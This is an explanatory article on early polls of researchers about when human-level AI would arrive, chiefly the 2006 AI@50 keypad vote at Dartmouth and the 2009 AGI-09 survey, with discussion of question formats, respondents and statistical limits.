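# Early polls of researchers on human-level AI: AI@50 (2006), AGI-09 (2009) and the small surveys up to 2012

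## Why did anyone poll researchers about human-level AI?

Human-level AI is a machine that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks, not just at one task such as playing chess or diagnosing infections. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether and when such a machine will exist. Between 2006 and 2012, a handful of conference organisers and academics polled groups of researchers about this.

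Two of these polls seem to point in opposite directions. In July 2006 Dartmouth College in New Hampshire hosted AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the field. Of the 123 people there who voted on the question by handheld keypad, 100 said that machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence only after more than fifty years, or never. Three years later 21 participants in AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build general machine intelligence, gave a median date of 2040 for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order.)

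### The 1956 conjecture and the retreat from it

The organisers of the 2006 poll took their wording from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name. It proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956 studying artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth, wrote it with Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information. They based the project on the conjecture that one can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

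The conjecture gives no date. It is about what is possible in principle, so someone who expects the first such machine in the year 3000 can accept it. The four did set a schedule for a much smaller goal. They hoped to make a "significant advance" within one summer on at least one of several problems, including the use of language and the forming of abstractions. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory for the higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. A good idea might remove that obstacle in any given year, which partly explains the optimism that followed.

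In 2006 the organisers of AI@50 turned the conjecture into a forecast by asking when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

In the fifty years between, researchers made promises they didn't keep. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers who ran a later poll, write in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the field moved swiftly from the 1955 vision to "grand promises" of general human-level AI within a few decades. Herbert Simon, another of the founders, predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. According to Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the field has gone several times from optimistic predictions and heavy investment ("AI spring") to disappointment, lost confidence and reduced funding ("AI winter").

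Accounts differ on how directly the forecasts caused the winters. *A brief history of AI* (2021) ties the first winter to overconfident predictions, which researchers had based on early successes with simple examples. A critical report by the British mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 then led to funding cuts in Britain, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States. A second winter came when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, cut its support. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises an account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who traces the winter of the 1980s to three conditions that came together, the first of them a fall in American government funding in the decade before. He also argues that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow field, although these were doing well in industry, and turned to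 topics on which they had made less progress. In his account, the field was therefore partly to blame. Still, a researcher who had lived through the winter could reasonably conclude that promising human-level machines put funding at risk.

Research in the meantime had moved to narrower problems. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nils Nilsson (1995), a Stanford computer scientist who had worked in AI for most of its history, described "a major shift of emphasis" from general-purpose programs to highly specialised "performance programs". He believed that the field was about to turn back towards general and humanlike competence, with the specialised programs as tools. But sixteen years later, in *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) still found that human-level AI, a core goal from the beginning, took up "only a fraction of the field's efforts".

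### The modesty norm

From the 1980s to the 2000s, the narrower work in academic AI came with an expectation that serious researchers would not promise human-level machines or predict when they would arrive. This expectation can be called the "modesty norm". Nobody wrote it down as a rule, and much of the evidence for it comes from people who disliked it.

Nilsson was one of them. He wrote that "conservatism" among AI researchers had led them to concentrate on "weak AI", meaning aids to human thought, and to move away from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence. In his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), the chapter after his account of the "AI winter" ends with a section titled "Scaling Back AI's Goals".

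The same book describes an ambitious project that left academia. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, then a professor at Stanford, decided to give computers common sense by having people enter millions of everyday facts by hand, a project he called Cyc. Lenat recalled that the head of a new industrial research consortium convinced him that he needed to "leave academia" if he was serious, and he did. This is only weak evidence for a norm, since the plan needed dozens of people over a decade and a university department would have struggled to pay for that, whatever its members thought of the goal.

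Nilsson's 2005 article in *AI Magazine*, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", is better known. It argued that people who say they are working towards human-level AI should mean it, though the title can sound like a sceptic's dismissal. In a passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for a living, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. To show that he meant this literally, he included a sample from an American job listing, with dishwashers, paralegals, geographers, roofers' helpers and marriage counsellors among the entries.

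Nilsson then anticipates that colleagues, "even those who strive for human-level AI", will object that the test is far too difficult and that nobody will ever automate all those jobs. He replies, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He acknowledges the difficulty himself, and in *Routes to the Summit* he compares the task to climbing an unconquered peak. His complaint is that researchers still use the term "human-level AI" but mean something less ambitious by it.

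The passage is only limited evidence for the modesty norm. The colleagues Nilsson imagines say that human-level AI is too hard, but they do not refuse to discuss it or call it disreputable. A researcher who sincerely thinks the goal is centuries away will sound much the same in public as one who privately thinks it is close but keeps quiet for the sake of a grant, and an outsider who reads only their published articles can hardly tell them apart.

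The old promises had damaged the field's credibility with outsiders. Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in *Skeptic* magazine around the time of the Dartmouth anniversary, called the whole enterprise a "futile quest" in its subtitle. In the introduction, the editor complained that computer scientists and futurists had for decades been announcing human-level AI as imminent. By 2006 the founders deserved that charge, but it was rather unfair to the many academics who had spent the intervening years on specialised programs.

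### Two communities to ask

In the 2000s, some researchers who still wanted to work on the original goal began calling it artificial general intelligence (AGI), to distinguish themselves from the task-specific work around them. From 2008 they held their own conferences. Müller and Bostrom, who polled the participants of one such meeting in 2012, describe them as "committed to the view" that AI research should return from technical details to general intelligence, and add that the vast majority of participants did technical work. AGI researchers therefore differed from the mainstream mainly in their goal. Anyone who wanted an expert opinion on human-level AI could now ask two communities, one of which had formed around the belief that the goal was worth pursuing immediately.

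AI@50 marked an anniversary, and its organisers wanted to project the field's future as well as celebrate its past. Baum and colleagues, who ran the AGI-09 poll, wanted to know whether human-level AI was a viable aim. Müller and Bostrom had noticed that some people worried about very capable machines arriving within a few decades, while others ignored the subject or took it for science fiction, so they set out to find how opinion was distributed. They did not expect to learn the true date, because they thought AI forecasts were often inaccurate and tended to cluster at about 25 years ahead no matter when one asked.

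Müller and Bostrom's list of notable earlier polls includes only one from before 2006. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed "intelligence at adult human level". The next poll on the list is AI@50, thirty-four years later. Müller and Bostrom don't claim that the list is complete, but a gap that long is roughly what one would expect if researchers in those years preferred not to raise the subject.

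### Two ways to ask for a date

The pollsters used two main formats. At AI@50, respondents chose one time range from a list: within 10 years, between 11 and 25 years, between 26 and 50 years, more than 50 years, or never. In the other format, respondents named years. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that human-level AI would exist. These years are the 10/50/90 per cent dates.

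Let F(t) be the probability a respondent gives that the machine will exist by year t. F(t) can only stay level or rise as t increases, and it never reaches 1 if she thinks the machine might never come. For the 10/50/90 question, she gives the three years at which F(t) reaches 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which is enough for a rough sketch of the whole curve. A bin question requires her to reduce the curve to one interval, and she has to decide how.

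A hypothetical researcher answering in 2006 might give human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2016, 10 per cent between 2017 and 2031, 30 per cent between 2032 and 2056, 50 per cent after 2056, and 5 per cent never. Her running total could then pass 10 per cent in 2026, 50 per cent in 2060 and 90 per cent in 2150.

In the 10/50/90 format she writes down those three years, and a journalist might report that she expects human-level AI around 2060 and sees some chance of it by 2026. With the Dartmouth menu she chooses "more than 50 years", because that bin holds both her 50 per cent date and the largest share of her probability. The journalist would then report that she thinks human-level AI is more than 50 years away. Both reports are accurate, but the second leaves out the 45 per cent chance she gives to its happening within 50 years, and it groups her with a colleague who gives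 that 1 per cent. If a hundred people with exactly her beliefs took part, all of them would choose "more than 50 years" in the bin poll, while the median 50 per cent date in the date poll would be 2060.

The Dartmouth question was about "the earliest" that machines would manage the feat, which our researcher might take to mean the first year in which it would not surprise her. She might then use her 10 per cent date, 2026, and press "between 11 and 25 years". This is two bins away from her other answer, even though her beliefs are the same.

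The formats also differ in how they count firm disbelief. On the Dartmouth menu, "never" was one of five answers and counted like the rest. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box beside each of the three probabilities but excluded those answers from their medians, so convinced sceptics did not affect the median years.

Most of the details in the table come from Müller and Bostrom, who collected the earlier polls so that they could word their own questions to make the results comparable. Their list includes a poll that Bostrom ran with his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg and an informal survey by Bruce Klein, who then worked at the AI company Novamente and at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI.

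| Year | Event or survey | Respondents | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's poll of computer scientists | 67 | Number of years, in five steps from 5 to more than 50 |
| 2006 | AI@50, Dartmouth College | 123 on the human-level question | One time bin out of five, by keypad |
| 2007 | Klein's informal survey | Müller and Bostrom give no number | Time frame for AI above human level, with comments |
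| 2009 | AGI-09 | 21 | Years for stated probabilities, on paper, not anonymous |
| 2011 | Winter Intelligence Conference (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 35 | 10/50/90 per cent dates, on paper, anonymous |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups | 170 | 10/50/90 per cent dates, online |

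## What did the AI@50 audience answer in 2006?

The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference: The Next Fifty Years (AI@50) ran from 13 to 15 July 2006. James Moor, a professor of philosophy at Dartmouth, directed it. He wanted it to assess how far the field had come since 1956 as well as mark the anniversary.

### The conference and the people in the room

The printed programme (Dartmouth College, 2006) listed 32 main speakers, five of whom had attended the 1956 project: McCarthy, Minsky, Oliver Selfridge, Trenchard More and Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff had gone in 1956 hoping to convince everyone that machine learning was important, and he was still working on it at 80.

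The 27 newer speakers came from most branches of the field. Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto gave a joint talk on neural networks, Eugene Charniak of Brown spoke on language, Rodney Brooks of MIT on robots and Jonathan Schaeffer of Alberta on games. Nilsson gave his talk "Routes to the Summit". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold technological forecasts, had a slot to himself on Friday afternoon. On Saturday another eight people, whose papers the organisers had selected from submissions, spoke on subjects such as self-improving AI and machine ethics. One of them was Vincent Müller, who ran his own poll with Bostrom six years later.

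The speakers disagreed a good deal about method. McCarthy still favoured logic, and Ronald Brachman of Yahoo! Research defended the old idea that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules. David Mumford, a mathematician at Brown, replied that probabilistic methods had gradually displaced "brittle logic", and Charniak said that statistics had taken over language processing "because it works". Pat Langley of Stanford argued that AI had to return to its roots in psychology to reach human level. Peter Norvig of Google was content with what worked, citing a system that translated between Arabic and English although nobody on its research staff spoke Arabic. With so little agreement on method, the audience was unlikely to agree on when human-level AI would arrive.

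Dartmouth's dean of the faculty and provost provided the first money for AI@50, and two foundations added to it. DARPA, the defence research agency, gave $200,000, according to The Dartmouth's *Daily Debriefing* (2006), a news column in the college's student paper. In return, DARPA wanted a report on, among other things, what the participants saw as the major research challenges of the next fifty years. This may be one reason the organisers asked their audience so many questions, although nobody has documented the connection.

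DARPA's money also allowed the conference to invite "twenty-five young post docs", according to the programme. Moor, writing after the event, counted several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students. He told The Dartmouth, in *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, that the idea was to "kind of pass the torch".

### The votes on the first day

Turning Technologies, a company in Youngstown, Ohio, lent the conference its TurningPoint audience response system. With such a system, a question appears on a screen with a numbered list of answers, each person presses a button on a small wireless keypad, and software counts the responses. The method is quick and needs no forms, but each question must have a short list of answers, and people can't explain their choices.

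The organisers put 39 multiple-choice questions to the audience: 12 on Thursday, 17 on Friday and 10 on Saturday. Müller and Bostrom later published the results of three of them, all from Thursday.

Thursday's third question was about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". It received 123 votes.

| Machines will simulate every aspect of human intelligence | Share | Votes |
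|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 6 |
| Between 11 and 25 years | 2% | 3 |
| Between 26 and 50 years | 11% | 14 |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 50 |
| Never | 41% | 50 |
| Total | 100% | 123 |

Only 23 of the 123 people who voted (19 per cent) chose a date up to 2056. The median answer was "more than 50 years", counting "never" as the latest answer. Six people chose the next 10 years and three chose the 15 years after that, which looks odd, but a few joke or mistaken votes would be enough to explain it.

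The fifth question asked how soon, at the earliest, people would understand the human brain's "basic operations (mental steps)" well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. It received 89 votes.

| We will understand the brain's basic operations well enough | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6% | 5 |
| Within the next 10 years | 12% | 11 |
| Within the next 25 years | 10% | 9 |
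| Within the next 50 years | 21% | 19 |
| Within the next 100 years or more | 29% | 26 |
| Never | 21% | 19 |
| Total | 100% | 89 |

The answer options here are clumsier. Their time ranges overlap, so somebody who expected the understanding in eight years could truthfully have pressed any of four buttons, though presumably most people took the shortest range that fitted. "Within the next 100 years or more" has no upper limit, so it groups a person who expected success in 2070 with one who expected it in 2500.

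The sixth question had the same form but asked about the brain's architecture, which the organisers explained as "how its organizational control is structured". It again offered the five answers from the simulation question, and 110 people voted.

| We will understand the brain's architecture well enough | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 11% | 12 |
| Between 11 and 25 years | 14% | 15 |
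| Between 26 and 50 years | 22% | 24 |
| More than 50 years | 40% | 44 |
| Never | 14% | 15 |
| Total | 100% | 110 |

The audience was much more hopeful about understanding the brain than about simulating all of human intelligence. Forty-four of the 89 voters (49 per cent) expected people to understand the mental steps within fifty years, and 51 of 110 (46 per cent) expected people to understand the brain's architecture in that time. "Never" received 41 per cent of the votes on the simulation question, 21 per cent on the mental steps and 14 per cent on the architecture. This difference matters when interpreting what the fifty people who chose "never" on the simulation question were rejecting.

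However, the percentages do not describe exactly the same people. At least 34 of those who voted on simulation did not vote on the mental steps, and the number of voters then rose by 21. Some may have been out of the room, and some may have disliked the question or the choices. The published figures are totals for each answer, so it is impossible to tell, for instance, how those who said "never" about simulation voted on the brain.

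### How the result reached print

For several years the result was hard to find. Moor's short report on the conference, published at the end of 2006, had a section on predictions for 2056 but left out the votes. The student newspaper's reporter did not mention them either. A blog about the conference did include information about the poll, and outsiders probably learned of it there.

In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a February 2010 magazine article about the AGI-09 poll, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) mentioned AI@50 as one of two earlier studies they knew of. They reported the two 41 per cent shares from its simulation question but not the number of voters. They wrote that their own, much more optimistic results agreed "in broad terms" with both studies, since all three suggested that significant numbers of informed people thought human-level AI likely around the middle of the century.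 This is a generous reading of the AI@50 poll, because at most 23 voters fit that description, those who chose a date up to 2056, and the article gave figures only for the other 100.

Luke Muehlhauser described the poll in 2013, in a footnote to an article on forecasting AI for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he then directed. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, published a page about the poll, *AI@50 Survey* (2014). AI Impacts gives the blog's address but notes that it "has since become inaccessible", and refers readers to Muehlhauser's footnote and a paper by Baum and the two Goertzels for further descriptions. These three accounts are not independent sources, because they cite one another or the same lost web page.

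Müller had been in the audience and knew about the votes. He and Bostrom asked the organisers for the figures, and Moor and Carey Heckman, who had sat on the steering committee, supplied them. The full counts appeared about a decade after the vote, in a chapter mainly about a different survey. AI Impacts still says on its page, last revised in December 2020, that it doesn't know how many people took part in the poll.

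The organisers' version also differs in wording. Goertzel and colleagues, Muehlhauser and AI Impacts all give the question as "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" The organisers' question is about machines, mentions learning separately, and is about "the earliest" date. The percentages match, so this is almost certainly the same vote. The organisers' text is probably closer to what the audience saw, since it comes from the people who ran the keypads and is an unfinished sentence with a menu of endings. If so, the audience was asked about the soonest this could happen, which the earlier accounts report as a question about when it would happen.

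The accounts also conflict on the number of questions. Goertzel and colleagues describe "a seven-question poll", which AI Impacts calls "seemingly informal", but the organisers' figures are 12, 17 and 10. Perhaps the blog's writer reported only seven of Thursday's twelve questions, or began a post before the day's voting had finished. This is a guess, but it would explain the discrepancy without anyone having misread their source.

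### Who voted?

The more serious disagreement is about who voted. Goertzel and colleagues call the voters "a handpicked group of academic AI researchers", most of whom did not work on AGI. Muehlhauser writes that many "were not AI experts but instead college students" who were attending the conference. If he is right, the 81 per cent who put human-level AI beyond 2056 or ruled it out were partly undergraduates, rather than all specialists.

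Dartmouth College's programme shows that the voters were not all "handpicked academic researchers". It lists 32 main speakers, eight people with submitted papers, and four who opened sessions or spoke in the evening, so about 45 people had some part on the stage. A few of these were not academics (Kurzweil ran his own company, and Charles Holland came from DARPA), and a few were not AI researchers, such as Sherry Turkle of MIT, who studies how people relate to computers. Even if all 45 had voted on the simulation question, about 80 of the 123 votes would have come from people who were there to listen.

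Some of those 80 were the young researchers whom DARPA paid for. The programme lists 25 of them, which would leave more than fifty other voters, but Moor later wrote that there were several dozen, which would leave perhaps thirty or forty. Some of the others must have been local academics, because many of the conference's fifteen advisory committee members worked on the campus where it was held. Others may have been undergraduates. Dartmouth teaches through the summer, so students could have walked in if the organisers admitted them and gave them keypads.

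Muehlhauser does not say how he knew about the college students, and AI Impacts repeats the claim with "probably" added. Müller was there, and he and Bostrom list many prominent AI researchers, a set of graduate students funded by DARPA, and "a few theoreticians", but no undergraduates. "College students" may have begun as a loose description of the DARPA group. If so, many of the voters Muehlhauser discounts were at the start of a research career in AI.

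The organisers' figures can't settle the matter, because they give no breakdown by occupation. But only 23 people in the whole room chose a date within fifty years, so if all 45 speakers voted, at least 22 of them must have answered "more than 50 years" or "never". About half of the invited experts or more would then have shared the majority view. However, the speakers may not all have voted. Some were due to appear only on Friday or Saturday and may not have arrived, and others may not have used their keypads.

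The same arithmetic also permits a result much more favorable to Muehlhauser, because the 80 or so listeners could have cast all fifty "never" votes. The figures are therefore equally consistent with none of the speakers answering "never" and with most of them doing so. Only a record of individual votes could narrow this down, and none has been published. Total attendance has not been published either, so it is unclear what share of the audience the 123 respondents made up.

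### What the speakers said aloud

The five veterans of 1956 also publicly discussed what AI would be like in another fifty years. Their answers differed more than one might expect from the keypad totals.

McCarthy thought human-level AI likely, but not assured, by 2056, though he had no particular breakthrough in view. If by "human-level AI" he meant simulating every aspect of intelligence, he belonged with the 23 optimists rather than the 100. In October 2006 he wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that the breakthrough he had hoped for in 1956 had not come and that new ideas were still necessary. He saw no "well accepted plausible plan for reaching human-level AI". The best programs did particular tasks, and a chess program did not know that it was one.

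McCarthy's own approach was to write common sense down in mathematical logic. This required nonmonotonic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from what is normally the case and withdrawing them on learning more. For example, one concludes that Tweety flies on being told that Tweety is a bird, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. He wrote that nobody had yet discovered how to do this in a sufficiently general way. He also wanted systems that could reason about their own methods of reasoning, but admitted that after all these years he had no specific proposals. His "likely by 2056" was therefore a judgement that fifty years is long enough to find several missing ideas. Someone who agreed with him about every obstacle could just as reasonably have chosen "more than 50 years".

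Selfridge did not expect human-level AI by 2056. He believed that computers would by then do more planning and take account of feelings, but would still fall short of people. His view matches that of the fifty people who chose "more than 50 years", unless he thought that machines would never reach human level.

More was the most doubtful of the five. He considered it very unlikely that machines would ever match the human imagination, and he hoped that people would always keep them under control. If imagination is an aspect of intelligence, as most people would say, his view is close to the "never" answer, although he left open a small chance that machines would succeed.

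Solomonoff took the opposite view and said that really smart machines were not far off. He thought the danger was political, because a disruptive technology like computing gives great power to individuals and governments who may misuse it. He also told The Dartmouth, the student newspaper, that he expected "a lot of progress in the next few years". He gave no date for the smart machines, so he can be counted among the optimists but not placed in a particular row of the table.

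Minsky largely sidestepped the question and gave no forecast to compare with the vote. He thought progress required a few bright researchers to follow their own good ideas instead of doing what their supervisors had done, and he complained that too many students were going into business or law.

Of the four veterans who committed themselves, two leaned towards machines of this kind within fifty years and two did not, while the audience split 23 to 100. Four people are far too few for comparing percentages, and these four were unusual in having spent their careers on the idea. These figures alone cannot show whether the rest of the room was hiding similar optimism.

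Kurzweil made the boldest forecast in his Friday afternoon talk, "Why We Can Be Confident of Turing Test Capability Within a Quarter Century", part of a session called "The Future of the Future". His title implied a date of about 2031. Many in the audience disagreed. In Thursday's vote on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, nine of 123 people chose a date within 25 years. His talk cannot have affected the vote, which took place the day before, though people could have read its title in the programme. Kurzweil's claim was also narrower than the question they voted on, because a machine might pass the Turing test long before it could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. No published result from the conference shows how many people would have agreed with his forecast for the Turing test alone.

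## What did the AGI-09 participants answer in 2009?

AGI-09, the second annual conference on artificial general intelligence, took place in Washington, DC, in March 2009. Ben Goertzel, Ted Goertzel and Seth Baum ran the survey there. Ben Goertzel headed the AI company Novamente, had helped start the conference series and was one of the best-known advocates of AGI. His father, Ted, was a sociologist, and Baum studied catastrophic risks. They published the highlights in a magazine in February 2010 and the full study in the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change* in January 2011.

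### The questionnaire

Baum and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from several earlier expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for probabilities on a question that the available measurements can't settle. Their main model was a 2006 climate science study in which Morgan, Adams and Keith collected expert judgements about aerosol forcing, the effect of fine particles in the air on the balance between the energy the Earth receives and gives off.

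The method suits a topic on which experts disagree, because it records how unsure each person is without pushing them towards a common answer. However, the aerosol specialists could draw on measurements and physical models of what they were estimating. Nobody had a comparable model of progress towards human-level AI, so the AGI-09 participants had to rely much more on intuition.

Participants filled in the survey on paper. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), it had standard questions and some follow-up questions for each individual. For each of four milestones, participants gave the years by which they saw a 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent chance of success, along with a "best estimate". They did this once assuming ordinary funding and again assuming a huge increase. The survey also covered whether the first AGI would have a body, which technical approach would produce it, whether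 it would need a quantum computer, and whether a computer emulation of a brain would be conscious.

The published 50 per cent dates are really the participants' best estimates, because the questionnaire had no question about a 50 per cent date. The two can differ. Suppose a participant thinks 2030 is the most likely single year for a milestone, but gives the milestone only a 35 per cent chance of happening by then because delays could be very long. Her best estimate is 2030, while her 50 per cent date might be 2045. AI Impacts checked the individual answers and found that one person, Participant 17, seems to have meant something other than a 50 per cent date. The other answers were consistent with 50 per cent dates, but this is weak evidence, because the 2030 in the example also lies between the participant's 25 and 75 per cent dates, as a real 50 per cent date would. If several people answered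 as she did, the published medians are too early.

### Who the 21 were

Goertzel and colleagues call the respondents "leading specialists". Eleven of the 21 worked in universities: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations, three led research at information technology organisations, and two were researchers at major corporations. The other two were a senior administrator at a nonprofit and a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

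The label "leading specialists" overstates the standing of a group with more PhD students than faculty members. But the AGI conferences were only a year old, and it is hard to say who else would have counted as a leading specialist in AGI.

A more serious problem is that the participants had chosen to attend AGI-09. Attending took time and usually money, and someone who thought human-level AI was centuries away had little reason to go. AI Impacts therefore considers the participants "highly selected" for optimism about timing. Müller and Bostrom give the response rate as unknown, so the 21 respondents could be nearly everyone who received a form or only a keen minority.

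The people at AGI-09 who were keenest to respond may also have been the most optimistic. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that in Müller and Bostrom's later survey, the AGI researchers were the group most willing to respond and typically gave earlier dates than everyone else. That comparison is between communities, so it makes the same pattern among individuals at AGI-09 plausible but doesn't prove it.

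Goertzel's involvement may have added to the effect. People who knew him or liked his work were probably easier to recruit, and because the survey was not anonymous, a PhD student who hoped to present at the next conference had a mild reason not to tell one of its founders that the enterprise was hopeless. His involvement may also have influenced what people said about methods. A strong majority thought that an "integrative design", which combines several techniques, was more likely to produce human-level AGI than any single technique, and Goertzel was building such a system at the time. Respondents may have chosen this answer out of politeness, but it is also a natural choice for anyone who isn't sure which technique will work, and no specific technique had more than a few strong supporters. Probability theory did best, and a few people were convinced that robotics would lead to human-level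 AGI soon.

Respondents were less polite in other answers. Many disagreed that their field needed a lot more money, and a sizeable minority apparently thought that machines would never surpass people.

Predictions about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast for people to follow, may also have influenced the participants' dates. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber projected a date of 2040 in a keynote at AGI-09, according to The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2009). Kurzweil, whose name was on the conference's best-paper award, had proposed 2045. The survey's median dates were the same two years, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for superhuman AI. The match could easily be a coincidence, because people who guess at distant years tend to choose multiples of five, which leaves only a few candidates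 near the middle of the century. It is also unclear whether the respondents filled in their forms before or after the keynote.

### Dates for four milestones

The survey used four milestones instead of one definition of human-level AI:

- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who in the United States is eight or nine years old;
- passing the Turing test;
- doing scientific work good enough to win a Nobel prize;
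- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence.

The table gives the median best estimate for each milestone, assuming ordinary funding, and the number of people who expected it within about twenty years.

| Milestone | Median best estimate | Expected it within about 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2030 | 8 of 21 |
| Turing test | 2040 | 9 of 21 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | 7 of 21 |
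| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 | 5 of 21 |

The medians for the first three milestones are from Müller and Bostrom, and the last is from *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). The counts come from people who read them off the chart in the magazine article by Goertzel and colleagues. One of the 21 respondents gave the shares for schoolwork and the Turing test in a blog post as 38 and 42 per cent, which correspond to eight and nine people. The counts for science and superhuman intelligence are from destinyland's post on the technology site Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*

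Individual participants were very uncertain. For the Turing test, the median date was 2020 for a 10 per cent chance of success and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance, so a typical respondent thought success could come within eleven years of the conference or take more than sixty. Goertzel and colleagues stress that even the most pessimistic respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to some of the milestones within a few decades. This is a modest claim, because "some" can include the school exam, and a person can give something a 10 per cent chance while expecting it not to happen.

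It is also unclear what the respondents took the Turing test to be. AI Impacts reports that the surveyors told those who asked to think of an hour-long test, because chatbots might trick a judge for five minutes. Those who didn't ask may have had the five-minute version in mind. Later readers disagree about what the surveyors themselves meant. Müller and Bostrom write that they assumed the test to cover all the intelligent behaviour of humans and nothing else. AI Impacts thinks they meant ordinary social conversation, because their paper says that one might expect Nobel-level science to take much longer than passing the test.

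### Which milestone comes first?

The median estimates had machines managing a child's schoolwork first, then conversation, then great science, which is probably the order most people would guess. Individual respondents disagreed about the order, except that they all placed superhuman intelligence last or tied with another milestone. Goertzel and colleagues were "somewhat surprised" by this.

Several respondents thought that winning a Nobel prize would be easier for a machine than passing the Turing test. In their view, a machine capable of great science would be intelligent enough for the test, but to pass it would also have to hide how clever it is and fake human weaknesses such as irrationality, mistakes and emotions. One of them added that human minds get bored, wander off a task and care about sexual attraction. He saw no good reason to spend time and money reproducing these traits,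 since they don't help with science. On this view, it could be a very long time before a machine passes the Turing test, because nobody would bother to build one that can.

Another respondent thought that the school exam might come first because better language processing could let a program pass it "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". If so, an early date for the exam is weak evidence about general intelligence.

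The blogging respondent suspected that people disagreed about the order partly because they had different Turing tests in mind. He had always assumed that the judges would know enough about psychiatry, the brain and AI to expose an inferior machine quickly. He suspected that many of the others were imagining an easier test because of ELIZA, a 1960s program that convinced some people they were reading the words of a human doctor. Someone who imagines expert judges will expect a machine to pass the test later than someone who imagines gullible ones, even if they agree about how fast AI will advance.

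The table also shows little difference between the milestones. The median estimate for schoolwork was ten years earlier than for the Turing test, yet one fewer of the 21 participants expected schoolwork within twenty years, a gap that one changed answer would have closed.

### Money and harm

Participants were asked to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year, though a misprint on some forms turned this into $1 billion. With either amount, the extra money brought their estimated dates forward by only a few years.

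In comments explaining their answers, many respondents said that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, which money would not produce. Some thought that massive funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to "making money and administration", or that in the long run it would corrupt the field and suppress dissenting views. Several pointed out that well-funded projects built on a single approach, such as Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project of the 1980s, had failed before. They favoured modest grants for many groups with different ideas over one crash programme.

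Goertzel and colleagues argue that these views are "very likely sincere", since the people who held them would have gained most from the money. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the respondents expected to receive the money. AGI researchers were outsiders in academic AI. If they thought a $100 billion programme would go to large established laboratories, as the remark about dissenting views suggests, they had nothing to gain from recommending it.

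The misprint makes the result less precise, because the two sums differ by a factor of a hundred, but it probably didn't matter much. Most of the recorded objections are to large sums in general and would apply to $1 billion too. The respondent who blogged, who was more hopeful about funding than most, believed that the right people could build AGI in ten years for "well under 500 million dollars", less than half the misprinted sum.

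The respondents hardly agreed about the risk of harm. They estimated the probability of an outcome bad for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military, or a private company seeking profit. Four people put it above 60 per cent for all three developers. Only four gave the same figure for each developer, so most respondents thought it mattered who built the machine first, although they disagreed about which developer was most dangerous. Several worried mainly about the machine itself, and others about the people who would control it.

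These estimates are hard to interpret, partly because "negative" could cover very different outcomes. One respondent predicted that within thirty years computers could do almost all the intellectual work of trained people "for pennies an hour", which would eliminate most well-paid jobs. Goertzel and colleagues call this disruptive but not necessarily bad. Someone else might have counted the same future as negative and given it a high probability, without having extinction or anything like it in mind.

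### How much can 21 answers show?

If the 21 participants were a random sample of AGI researchers, which is a generous assumption, how close would their median be to that of all AGI researchers?

The sample median is the 11th of the 21 answers, ordered from earliest to latest. Let M be the median we would get by asking every AGI researcher. Each person in a random sample is as likely to answer before M as after it, so the number of answers before M behaves like the number of heads in 21 coin tosses. M can be earlier than the 6th answer only if five or fewer answers come before it. Five or fewer heads occur in 27,896 of the 2,097,152 possible sequences, or 1.3 per cent. The chance that M is later than the 16th answer is the same, so the probability that M lies between the 6th and 16th answers is about 97 per cent.

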